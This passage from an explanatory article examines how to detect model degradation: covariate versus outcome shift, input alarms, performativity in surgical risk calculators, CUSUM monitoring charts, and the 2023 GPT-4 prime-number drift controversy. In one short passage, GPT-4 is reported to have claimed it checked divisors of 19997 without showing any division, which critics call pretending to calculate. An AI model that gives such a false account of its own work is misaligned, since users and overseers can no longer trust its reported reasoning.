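Singh and colleagues moved another readmission model from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, and accuracy fell by 6.1% on average. The covariate test identified a group with a drop of 15.4%, which made up 41.8% of the safety-net hospital's patients. The patient's number of emergency department visits was the most suspicious feature for both covariate and outcome shift. When the same feature comes up for both, its definition may have changed, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number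 from their records differently. After they corrected it, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in any group.

SHIFT can also miss real drops. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each side, it detected a harmful covariate shift in 94% of runs but a harmful outcome shift in only 56%. The older tests that Singh and colleagues tried did worse.

They also returned to the insurance model, using new samples from Nebraska and Louisiana. This time demographic features could explain the drops, whereas the explanation in the 2024 analysis was income. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the earlier method used demographics as its baseline and could not rank them. But a developer who had read only the 2024 paper would have started the repair in a different place from one who had read only the later paper.

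### When outcome shift is only hidden case mix

Outcome shift counts as degradation only if the record captures severity well enough. Suppose that cases with record x are either mild or severe, and that the record doesn't show which. The conditional loss is then itself an average over mild and severe cases, and the formula splits its change in the same way as before:

L₁(x) − L₀(x) = (change in the share of severe cases) × (old loss on severe cases − old loss on mild cases) + (average change in loss on cases of the same severity)

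Only the second part is degradation, but if the log doesn't record severity, you can measure only the total drop. The long requests in the opening example posed this problem, and so did weekend patients until researchers added early warning scores to the records.

The features can measure severity imperfectly, as long as the severity they miss is distributed the same way in both periods. An analyst can't confirm this from the log, but can calculate how large a hidden change in severity would have to be to explain the shift in outcomes. If severe cases fail 30 percentage points more often than mild ones, a 4.5-point shift requires 15 more severe cases in every hundred with the same record. If people who know the cases find that implausible, hidden severity can't be the whole explanation, and it is worth looking for a fault in the system, a change in the records or a change in what people did.

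Cai and colleagues deliberately created this problem with a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. They left education out of the data, trained the model in West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. Their method attributed much of the drop to outcome shift. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people with the same recorded data had a different chance of having a job there. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginians, its accuracy in Maryland reached 70%, even though the training data included no outcomes from Maryland.

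They knew which feature was missing because they had removed it, but an analyst with an ordinary log has to think of the feature first and then hope that someone recorded it.

The split also depends on how the analyst describes the cases. Cai and colleagues tested two classifiers of satellite images on photographs taken several years after the training images. They used each classifier's internal summary of a picture as the features for the split. One classifier was trained to make old and new pictures look alike in this summary. This made its covariate shift smaller, but its outcome shift was much larger, and it did no better on the new pictures than the ordinary classifier. An operator who sorts requests to a language model by an automatic summary of their text has the same problem, because two requests with similar summaries may not be equally hard.

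Even a complete list of symptoms may not be enough if the disease causes the symptoms. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have flu, and that 90% of patients with flu cough, compared with 20% of the others. One in three coughing patients then has flu. If flu spreads to 40% of patients, three in four do. A model that always predicts "no flu" for coughing patients goes from being wrong about a third of them to being wrong about three quarters. Under the formula, this counts as an outcome shift, although patients with flu are just as likely to cough as before and only their number has grown.

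Zhang and colleagues give a mathematical example in which two different causes produce exactly the same rise in loss. They conclude that an analyst must know the causal diagram to attribute the rise to the right cause. Their method also assumes that the data contain every variable in the diagram, so it can't account for severity that the data don't record.

### When covariate shift reveals a real weakness

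Operators may attribute a drop in accuracy from covariate shift to cases that are inherently harder to predict, and sometimes they are right. If heart-failure patients with any given record had about a 50% chance of readmission, no model using those records could be right much more than half the time.

*Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses a simulation to separate this kind of difficulty from avoidable error. It compares a model trained on old data with an ideal model that uses the true probabilities in the new data. As the data shift, the ideal model's performance changes too, because the cases become harder or easier to predict. The gap between the two models is the error that better training could remove.

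That part can be large. Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under, a sample that a survey near a college campus might produce. Most of them were still students, so their employment was easy to predict. On the general population, the model was right 66% of the time. The method correctly attributed the drop to covariate shift, mainly to cases that were rare or absent in training. With more data from people of all ages, accuracy rose to 73%.

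In a second test, the training data included older people but had too many young ones. Giving the older people more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data. In both tests, the population had a different age mix from the training data, and the model had a fault that its developers could fix.

An ideal model exists only in simulations, but an operator can train a new model on recent cases and compare it with the old one on other recent cases. Because both models are tested on the same cases, a harder mix can't by itself make the old one look worse than the new one. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, did this with the records of over 1.6 million patients, most of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They predicted 242 outcomes, such as new diagnoses and abnormal blood tests, in different years from 2015 to 2020,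 which gave 1,010 comparisons. The newer model was clearly better for patients as a whole in 9.7% of these comparisons.

In 93.0% of the comparisons, the newer model was clearly better for at least one group of patients, but the search specifically targeted patients on whom the old model did worse, and it could use the outcome to define them. One of the researchers' examples is people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer, a group nobody could identify at the time of the prediction. The 9.7% is a better guide to how often an operator would gain from replacing a year-old model.

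Such a comparison shows whether retraining would help now, but not whether the old model does worse than it used to, since a better model may have been possible from the start.

### Alarms that watch only the inputs

All of these methods need outcomes, which often arrive late. A lender may learn only after months that a borrower has defaulted. Many operators therefore watch the model's inputs and raise an alarm when those change.

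*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested such an alarm on the records of 143,049 patients in the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, from 2010 to August 2020. The monitored model predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. It used 91 features, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

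The alarm tests whether a model trained on the old data produces the same distribution of outputs for old and new records, rather than comparing the 91 features one by one. The researchers chose this design because it was best at detecting artificial changes, such as random noise added to the records. They repeat the test every day on the previous 14 days of records.

The alarm detected differences between age groups, between academic and community hospitals, and between patients who came from nursing homes or other acute hospitals and other patients. It also went off when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP (used to detect heart failure) and D-dimer (used to rule out blood clots). It did not go off when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. It found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but the 14-day windows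 showed one in April 2020, during the first wave.

Performance worsened in several of the flagged situations. After the change in BNP testing, the model's C statistic fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. But an alarm doesn't show whether performance has improved or worsened. When the researchers applied a model from community hospitals to academic ones, the C statistic fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or over and rose by 0.07 for younger patients, although another measure of accuracy got worse for both groups.

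This kind of alarm can detect changes in a model's input records that affect its outputs, but it can't detect a pure outcome shift. If patients with the same records began to die more often, the model's inputs and outputs would stay the same, so the alarm would not go off even though the predictions had become wrong. It did not go off for the new troponin test, but this shows only that the model's outputs did not change detectably. They may still have become less accurate.

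Subasri and colleagues also used the alarm to decide when to retrain the model, and report that this worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. They also report that it raised the C statistic by 0.44 compared with a model left unchanged during the pandemic. That figure is hard to accept because the C statistic can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, little better than ranking patients at random.

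Changes in how data are recorded can set off an input alarm as easily as changes in the patients. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) analysed 12 years of records from a Boston hospital without looking at model performance. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital adopted a new version of the international disease codes, even though the researchers had grouped the old and new codes into common categories to reduce the effect.

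Models that predict deaths in hospital also performed differently across the two clusters. But with only 12 yearly data points and one main break, anything else that changed at about the same time would fit the data equally well. The admission dates are also uncertain by up to a year.

After an alarm, an operator might estimate current performance from the inputs alone. Leest and colleagues tested two ways to do this on their music streaming model. The first, reweighting old cases, is accurate if the subscribers have changed. The second matches each current record to an old one and assumes the outcome stayed the same, which works if only the way data is recorded has changed. Its F1-score estimate was off by 0.05 when a data join broke, but by 0.41 when subscribers actually became less active.

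When both changes happened together, reweighting was off by 0.11 and matching by 0.36, while the assumption that nothing had changed was off by 0.06. An operator can't tell from the inputs alone which method to trust. An operator who logs whether each join succeeded can tell the false zeros from the real ones. Without the log, the operator has to wait for the outcomes or look them up early for a sample of cases.

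## A surgical risk calculator in the pandemic: monitoring when staff act on predictions

Even prompt and accurate outcome data can mislead an operator if staff act on the predictions. Suppose a calculator correctly gives each of 100 surgical patients a 40% risk of nausea after the operation under standard care, and an extra drug halves that risk. If nobody gets the drug, 40 patients have nausea. If anaesthetists give it to half of them, 30 have nausea, 20 untreated and 10 treated. If they come to trust the calculator and treat everyone, 20 have nausea. The calculator predicts 40 cases each time, so it looks worse as more patients get the drug and fewer have nausea.

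This is performativity, and it appears in the log as an outcome shift, because patients with the same recorded features now have fewer bad outcomes. If the calculator were retrained on these outcomes, it would predict a 20% risk for such patients. Anaesthetists might then stop giving them the drug, and 40 in every 100 would have nausea again.

Performativity can also make a model look better than it is. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the model predicts that the patient will die, the death counts as a correct prediction, even if the patient would have lived with treatment.

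### Checking only the untreated patients

Many clinical models predict outcomes under standard care, so an operator could compare their predictions with the outcomes of patients who received only standard care. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) shows that this comparison can still be misleading if the operator tracks an average error rate.

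Suppose there are also 100 patients with a 10% risk, and that the calculator predicts "no nausea" for anyone whose risk is below 50%. Its error rate among untreated patients is then the share who have nausea. At first, anaesthetists treat half of each group at random. Of the 100 untreated patients, 50 have a 10% risk and 50 have a 40% risk, so 25 have nausea. Later, anaesthetists treat 10 of the low-risk patients and 90 of the high-risk ones. Of the 100 patients now untreated, 13 have nausea (9 of the 90 at low risk and 4 of the 10 at high risk). The error rate has fallen from 25% to 13%, although neither the calculator nor the patients have changed. If anaesthetists stopped trusting the calculator, the rate would rise again and look like degradation.

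Selection at hospital admission caused a similar problem, but here the calculator itself influences who stays in the data. When Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated a change in clinicians' trust, a chart of the overall error rate gave far more false alarms than it should have.

They therefore monitor calibration. A calculator is calibrated if 10% of the patients it gives a 10% risk have the outcome, and the same holds for every other level of risk. In the example, it stays calibrated for untreated patients in both periods. The C statistic instead measures how well a calculator ranks patients. A calculator that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated but can't rank them.

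### A score for each case

An operator who checks calibration after every patient needs a rule for deciding when a run of bad results is more than bad luck. Factories have used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for this since the 1950s. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) adapted it to surgery, where some patients are much more likely to die than others.

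Their chart compares two hypotheses: that the odds of death are what the risk model predicts, and that they have doubled. If a patient's predicted risk is p, doubling the odds raises it to 2p / (1 + p). A death is then 2 / (1 + p) times as likely under the second hypothesis as under the first, and a survival is 1 / (1 + p) times as likely. The patient's score is the natural logarithm of this ratio:

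score after a death = log(2 / (1 + p))

score after a survival = log(1 / (1 + p))

Deaths add to the running total and survivals subtract from it. The chart resets the total to zero whenever it would fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't hide a later decline. The chart signals when the total reaches a set limit.

Steiner and colleagues used records of 6,994 heart operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They fitted the risk model to the first two years of data using the Parsonnet score, which combines facts known before surgery, such as age, diabetes and kidney function. Predicted risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. The table shows five imaginary patients with scores taken from the paper.

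| Patient | Predicted risk | Result | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | Survives | −0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5% | Dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 54% | Dies | +0.26 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 54% | Survives | −0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.5% | Survives | −0.02 | 0.48 |

The death of a low-risk patient counts for more because it is more surprising. With Steiner and colleagues' limit of 4.5, seven such deaths in a row would set off the alarm, compared with 18 in a row among patients with a 54% risk.

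A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real decline. At a limit of 4.5, the chart runs for an average of 9,600 patients before a false alarm, which is about nine years at this centre. If the odds of death double, it signals after an average of 215 patients, or about two and a half months. If those patients all had the centre's average risk of 6.6%, about 12 more of them than expected would die. Nine years is only the average time to a false alarm, and the chance of one within the first 1,000 patients is roughly one in ten.

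A chart that adds up actual minus expected deaths, with its limit set so that false alarms are equally rare, takes 485 patients to detect the same doubling. In *Debate*, Woodall and Steiner also found in simulations that the risk-adjusted CUSUM did much better than the variable life adjusted display, a widely used chart for tracking surgical results case by case.

At the heart centre, risk adjustment removed two signals. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were doing better than their colleagues. The adjusted chart showed them doing as well as expected for their easier cases. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled a problem at the end of 1994, but the adjusted chart did not.

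The adjusted chart can still be unfair to senior surgeons. When a trainee's operation ran into serious difficulty, a senior surgeon took over and the case went on the senior surgeon's record. The Parsonnet score can't allow for this because it describes the patient before the operation. It also leaves out lung disease and how difficult the arteries are to operate on. Steiner and colleagues defend these omissions, arguing that surgeons assess both factors themselves and could exaggerate them to make their results look better. They recommend that an independent clinician examine the deaths behind any signal.

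### A chart with moving limits

The heart surgery chart has to be designed to detect a particular change, such as a doubling of the odds, and it assumes the risk model is exactly right. When Steiner and colleagues refitted the model to resampled data, the experienced surgeon's total briefly crossed the limit in some of the repeats. The limit is also fixed and chosen for a particular mix of patients, which is a problem for a calculator because the mix of untreated patients changes as clinicians' trust in it changes.

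The score-based CUSUM of Feng, Gossmann and colleagues addresses all three problems. It first estimates how often patients at each predicted risk actually have the outcome, using a baseline group in which the operator assumes nothing has changed yet. A calculator that was wrong from the start will therefore not set off the alarm unless its errors change.

In the simplest version, each later patient's score is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the expected risk. With an expected risk of 40%, a patient who has nausea scores +0.6 and one who doesn't scores −0.4. The chart can also total the scores after multiplying each by the predicted risk or another recorded feature. This makes an excess of cases among high-risk patients less likely to cancel out a shortfall among low-risk ones. After each patient or small batch, the chart adds up the scores from every possible starting point to the present and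 takes the total furthest from zero.

The monitoring method updates the expected risks over time, but scores each patient using only earlier patients' data. To set the limit, it keeps the real sequence of patients and repeatedly draws new outcomes at random, as if nothing had changed. If the operator accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm over the whole period and spreads it evenly, 5% of these simulated histories should have crossed the limit by halfway. Because the simulations use the patients who remained untreated, the limit adjusts when that group changes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues call it a dynamic control limit.

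The operator no longer has to guess the size of a decline in advance, but detection is probably somewhat slower. In the method's simplest version, the score is actual minus expected outcomes. In heart surgery, a score of this kind took 485 patients instead of 215 to detect a doubling of the odds. The false alarm rate is also too high when the baseline group is small.

### When untreated patients can stand in for everyone

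The untreated patients can show how calibration is changing for patients in general if one of two conditions holds.

The first is conditional exchangeability, here between treated and untreated patients. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those staff treat must have the same probability of the outcome under standard care as those they don't treat. This is true if staff decide whom to treat using only the prediction, or the prediction and chance. If they also use other recorded features, the operator can make the comparison among patients who share those features too.

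Suppose that half of the 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40% were sick after an earlier operation, and the calculator's data don't include this. Their true risk is 60%, and the other patients' risk is 20%. If anaesthetists choose 50 patients at random for the extra drug, 40% of the untreated patients have nausea, as predicted. If they instead ask about earlier operations and treat the 50 who were sick before, only 20% of the untreated patients have nausea, and the calculator wrongly appears to overestimate the risk.

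The second condition allows such a bias as long as it doesn't change over time. Suppose anaesthetists always treat the 50 patients who were sick before. At first they also treat 10 of the others, leaving 40 untreated, and 8 of those have nausea. Later, when they trust the calculator more, they treat 40 of the others, leaving 10 untreated, and 2 of those have nausea. The rate among untreated patients is 20% both times, 20 points below the true average. If something then raises everyone's risk by 10 points, the rate among untreated patients rises to 30%. Both rates are 20 points too low, but the chart can still detect the 10-point change. The bias has to stay constant in percentage points, so the chart must measure changes in percentage points rather than in odds.

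This condition fails if staff change how they use what they know. Suppose they first choose patients to treat at random, then start asking about earlier operations to decide whom to treat, just as everyone's risk rises by 10 percentage points. The rate among untreated patients then falls from 40% to 30%, although the true average risk has risen to 50%.

An operator can't confirm either condition from the log, because nobody knows how the treated patients would have fared without treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated what happens when the second condition fails. In the worst case, staff changed how they chose patients just as calibration worsened, and the chance of detecting the decline fell by 30%. They consider this unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when performance declined. But a single outside event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, can change both the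 patients and how staff treat them.

### The nausea calculator

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested the chart on past records of 2,434 patients from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery from facts known before the operation, such as age, sex, smoking and blood test results. They left the model unchanged, used 200 patients as the baseline and started monitoring in mid-December 2019. The chart signalled in late 2020, as did a Bayesian method run for comparison.

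They offer three possible explanations: the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, different kinds of patients were having surgery during the pandemic, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The first is a change in what staff did, and the other two are changes in the cases. The model was frozen, so none of them is a fault in the software. They didn't test which explanation is right.

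A change in case mix would set off this chart only if patients with the same predicted risk had become more or less likely to have nausea. An increase in high-risk patients would not set it off by itself if the model gave those patients correspondingly higher risks. The change in drugs could have caused a signal in two ways. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues counted patients as treated if they received at least two drugs from a list of five, so a change in how the department used a single drug would alter "standard care". The department may also have changed which patients got two drugs. In that case, the remaining patients would no longer be comparable with the baseline.

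The researchers assumed conditional exchangeability given the predicted risk alone. That is doubtful, because an anaesthetist who knows that a patient was sick after an earlier operation may give extra drugs whatever the model predicts. They also set the limit to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, so the signal could be due to chance. The data came from past records, so the anaesthetists presumably never saw the model's predictions. The case therefore tests whether the chart can be used when doctors treat patients selectively, but not whether it works under performativity.

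The researchers also tested a version of the model that they retrained after every ten patients. It didn't set off an alarm, and its C statistic rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still not much better than ranking patients at random. They began monitoring this version only in October 2020, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

### Why too much trust delays detection

The more closely clinicians follow a calculator, the fewer high-risk patients receive only standard care, so an operator can learn less about the calculator's errors among them. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues simulated three levels of trust in a calculator whose calibration worsened most among patients at the highest predicted risk. Under their formula, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% has about a one in two chance of receiving only standard care when trust is low, one in five when it is medium, and about one in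 4,000 when it is high. The worsening calibration took longer to detect as trust increased.

The researchers also tried a chart that monitors average performance and reweights untreated patients to represent everyone. In the high-trust simulation, an untreated patient with an 80% risk would count as about 4,000 patients. This chart never detected the decline, even though the researchers gave it the true treatment probabilities, which a real operator wouldn't know.

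High trust doesn't always delay detection. When calibration worsened equally among patients with the highest and lowest predicted risks, the chart took about as long to detect the change at every level of trust, because low-risk patients rarely get extra treatment and so stay in the data. The risk of late detection is greatest when calibration worsens only for the patients the calculator flags and staff treat nearly all of them.

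### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

A hospital can avoid relying on staff's choices by deciding some treatments at random. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) examines what randomisation adds, using a simulated model of unplanned readmission that predicts each patient's risk with and without a follow-up appointment after five days. The paper compares three things a hospital could monitor, each with ordinary data and with data from randomised treatment. The table lists the assumptions behind each of the six procedures.

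| What the hospital monitors | With ordinary data | With randomised data |
|---|---|---|
| How often "yes" and "no" predictions are right on average | Patients with and without follow-up are alike, given the recorded facts; every patient has some chance of either option | Every patient has some chance of either option, which the design guarantees |
| The same, in each of several groups chosen in advance | The same two assumptions | The same single assumption |
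| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any group | Patients with and without follow-up are alike, given the recorded facts | None |

With ordinary data, the first two criteria also require a preliminary study of how staff choose patients for follow-up. The third doesn't, because it compares predictions with outcomes under whichever option each patient received, but it is less closely tied to familiar measures of accuracy. An alarm may also mean that the model was badly calibrated for some small group from the start.

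The researchers ran twelve simulations in which readmission risk suddenly rose for everyone or for one group, either with or without follow-up. Among the procedures that allowed for performativity, those using the third criterion were consistently the best at detecting the model's decline. A procedure that ignored performativity was fastest when the whole population was affected, partly because follow-up had already prevented some predicted readmissions and made the model look worse, but it was one of the slowest in other simulations.

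Randomisation sped up detection only when the risk had risen among patients with follow-up, because it assigned more patients to follow-up and so gave the chart more relevant cases. When the risk had risen among patients without follow-up, randomisation slowed detection because it left fewer patients in that group. It made little difference for the third criterion, and the researchers conclude that monitoring this criterion with ordinary data would be a reasonable choice for the hospital.

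That conclusion depends on the design of the simulations. In the simulated data, staff's choices depended only on the patient's recorded facts, the model's output and factors unrelated to the patient, so patients with and without follow-up were comparable. The simulations therefore couldn't show the main benefit of randomisation, which is to make these groups comparable when staff also use information that isn't in the records.

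### Assigning predictions at random

Randomisation can also show whether predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions at random and comparing the outcomes before anyone trains or deploys a model. If patients randomly labelled "high risk" do better or worse than those randomly labelled "low risk", the label must have caused the difference.

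They also estimate how many cases this takes. If a and b are the shares of the two groups that have the outcome, the number needed in each group, at the usual 5% significance level, is:

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

Suppose anaesthetists give the extra drug to everyone labelled "high risk" and to nobody labelled "low risk", so that 20% of the first group and 40% of the second have nausea. The formula gives about 40 patients per group. If staff mostly ignore the labels and the rates are 38% and 40%, it gives about 4,600 per group. Gower-Winter and Krempl call settings with too few available cases "regions of indistinguishability".

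These numbers are too low for planning a study. The formula gives the sample size at which the expected result only just reaches significance, so a study of that size would miss the effect about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about twice as many patients.

The researchers had no dataset built for this purpose, so they used records from a Japanese online fashion shop that had placed some of its recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page at random. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014), but they found no effect in the women's section (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it only about half the time with samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't really a prediction, so these results show that the test can work on real data but are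 little evidence of how common performativity is.

The test can also miss performativity if a label helps some patients and harms others, because the effects may cancel out on average. The test would be hard to justify in a hospital because it means giving doctors false risk estimates. Hiding a real calculator's output for a random share of patients would be easier to defend, and would show how much the calculator changes outcomes. Neither experiment would show whether the calculator had become less accurate.

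### How many medical AI tools have a monitoring plan

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review covered 692 devices and counted those whose approval documents included a prospective study for such surveillance, so companies may be monitoring some of the other devices without mentioning it in those documents.

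Newer figures measure different things. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* finds that 16.7% of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had a reported plan for future software changes. Such a plan sets out how the maker may update a device, but having one doesn't mean anyone checks whether the device still works. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% did some monitoring after introducing AI in 2024, but most of the hospitals that did had no continuous check for drift.

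According to *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA draft guidance from 2025 says manufacturers should have a plan for monitoring a device's performance once it is on the market. If staff act on a calculator's predictions, the plan would also have to record which patients the staff treated.

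## GPT-4 and the prime numbers: when the test set has its own case mix

Questions to a language model, unlike operations on patients, are easy to repeat. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, while OpenAI offered both. One test asked whether a given number was prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, they reported that accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

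Both versions got identical questions, so a shift in case mix between March and June can't explain the fall in accuracy. But a fixed test also has a case mix, chosen by its designers, and this one consisted of 500 primes. A model that always answers "prime" would score 100% on it, and one that always answers "not prime" would score zero. A change in the model's usual answer therefore looked like a loss of mathematical ability.

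Many readers took the result for a collapse in GPT-4's performance. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* mentions headlines about whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. Fortune (2023) misreported the test, presenting the percentages as if the researchers had repeatedly asked about a single number, 17077.

### Capability and behaviour

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published on the website AI as Normal Technology. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always labeled them prime, while the June version almost always labeled them composite. GPT-3.5 switched in the opposite direction. They concluded that all four versions were guessing and "equally awful" at the task.

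More broadly, they distinguish capability, which is what a model can do, from behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. By their account, a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, a first stage so expensive that developers never repeat it. Developers regularly repeat fine-tuning, which is cheaper and mostly shapes behaviour, so behaviour should change a lot between versions and capability should change little. Kapoor suggested to Scientific American that fine-tuning on more composite numbers had changed GPT-4's default answer from "yes" to "no". That was speculation, since OpenAI had not disclosed what it trained the model on.

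The distinction is clearest in the paper's programming test, which used 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the site's checks fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%. GPT-4's ability to write correct programs had not declined and may have improved, though a rise from 26 problems to 35 could be chance.

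Formatting also helped raise one of GPT-4's scores. On a test that required it to look up facts in Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the test software often couldn't read the March version's answers, even when they were right.

Whether a change in behaviour matters depends on who is using the model. The formatting marks are harmless to someone reading the code in a chat window, but they break a product that runs the code automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say frustrated users will find little comfort in knowing the capability still exists if they need new prompts to use it. An operator who sees failures rise after an update has a real problem even if only the model's behaviour has changed, though in that case a new prompt or a line of code that strips the marks may solve it.

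### Adding the composite numbers

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. Accuracy on the combined test fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. These averages hide how each version did on each kind of number, but the formula for an average recovers it:

accuracy = share of primes × accuracy on primes + share of composites × accuracy on composites

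Overall accuracy on a test is the accuracy on each kind of question, weighted by that kind's share of the test. This test was half primes and half composites, so if the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got 70.4% of the composites right to score 84.0% overall. The same calculation for June gives 99.8% on composites. The paper's breakdown of the June answers confirms this. Composites correctly identified made up 49.9% of all answers and primes wrongly called composite made up 48.8%, so the June version got 12 of the 500 primes right.

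With these figures, one can work out how the two versions would have scored on tests with other mixes.

| Share of primes in the test | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the first test) | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 50% (the revised test) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| 11% (all whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000) | 73.4% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 70.4% | 99.8% |

The June version scores higher whenever fewer than about 24% of the numbers are prime. If the researchers had drawn 1,000 whole numbers at random from the range, they would probably have reported that GPT-4 had improved by 16 points.

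That improvement would have been worthless, because the June version labelled nearly every number composite. A better measure is how much more often a version answers "prime" for primes than for composites, which doesn't depend on how many of each the test contains. The March version answered "prime" for 97.6% of primes and 29.6% of composites, a gap of 68 points. The June version did so for 2.4% of primes and 0.2% of composites, a gap of about 2 points. On these numbers, GPT-4 really had almost stopped distinguishing primes from composites.

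### Was every version guessing?

This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who found that the March version couldn't tell primes from composites either. But the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and discarded any product with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't use a shortcut such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5.

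A model that called multiples of 2 or 5 composite and everything else prime would score 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version. If it also recognised multiples of 3, it would catch about 82% of the composites, well above the 70% implied for March. One March answer in the paper includes the false statement that 4323 (3 × 1441) is not divisible by 3.

A matching score doesn't prove that the model worked this way. Chen and colleagues read the March version's reasoning for eight randomly chosen numbers, which are too few to settle the question. They judged the reasoning mostly sound and found the right conclusion in seven cases. For 19997, the model listed the primes it needed to try and then stated that none of them divides the number, without showing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as pretending to calculate. When Chen and colleagues asked again, the model went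 through the primes one at a time.

Writing out the steps helped the March version, which scored 84.0% when told to think step by step and 59.6% without that instruction. The June version did not follow the instruction. Its replies averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March, and it scored 51% with or without the instruction.

"Guessing" therefore describes the June version well but doesn't quite fit the March version, which probably made a crude check of the easy numbers and called the rest prime. The critics were right that neither version could reliably identify primes, but their test contained no easy composites, so it couldn't show that the June version had stopped making the check. Composites include both easy and hard cases, and each team's conclusion depended on which ones it had chosen.

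### What a fixed test can miss

A fixed test rules out a change in who arrives and also lets an analyst compare answers question by question. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. Some answers would change anyway, because the models' outputs are partly random. When Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs.

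The main drawback of a test set is that its case mix may differ from the system's real work. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* notes that SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming test, consists of 500 Python tasks, so a team that writes in Go can't use it to tell whether a model has become worse at Go. The scoring may also be unrealistic. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that software maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic checks.

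If the test includes every kind of request, an operator can correct the mix by putting the shares from the real log into the formula above. This correction, called standardisation, fails when the kinds are too broad, as "composite" was. Replaying a sample of real requests gives a more realistic mix from the start.

Reweighting can't make up for cases the test leaves out. A test of short questions won't detect a fault that affects only long conversations, and a test that runs at night may miss one that appears only under heavy load. Anthropic's internal evaluations missed real faults in its Claude models in 2025.

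A fixed test can also become unreliable if its questions get into a model's training data. The score may then rise because the model has memorised the answers, which can hide a decline on new questions. Keeping the questions private reduces this risk, but every run still sends them to the provider.

### Repeated tests of served models

A large enough change is easy to see. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tested OpenAI models for 18 months on the same task, predicting the bandgap, an electronic property of materials. The typical error shifted by nearly half a unit in one day, which the paper traced to a change OpenAI made to the endpoint on 20 November 2024.

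Detecting smaller changes takes a more careful design. *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found* (NinjaHawk, 2026) describes a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that began less than three days after the model's launch. The model first answered 2,336 exam and mathematics questions four times each. About 97% of the questions couldn't reveal small changes because the model got them right every time or wrong every time. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model sometimes got right and ran them every day with the same prompts, software and grading.

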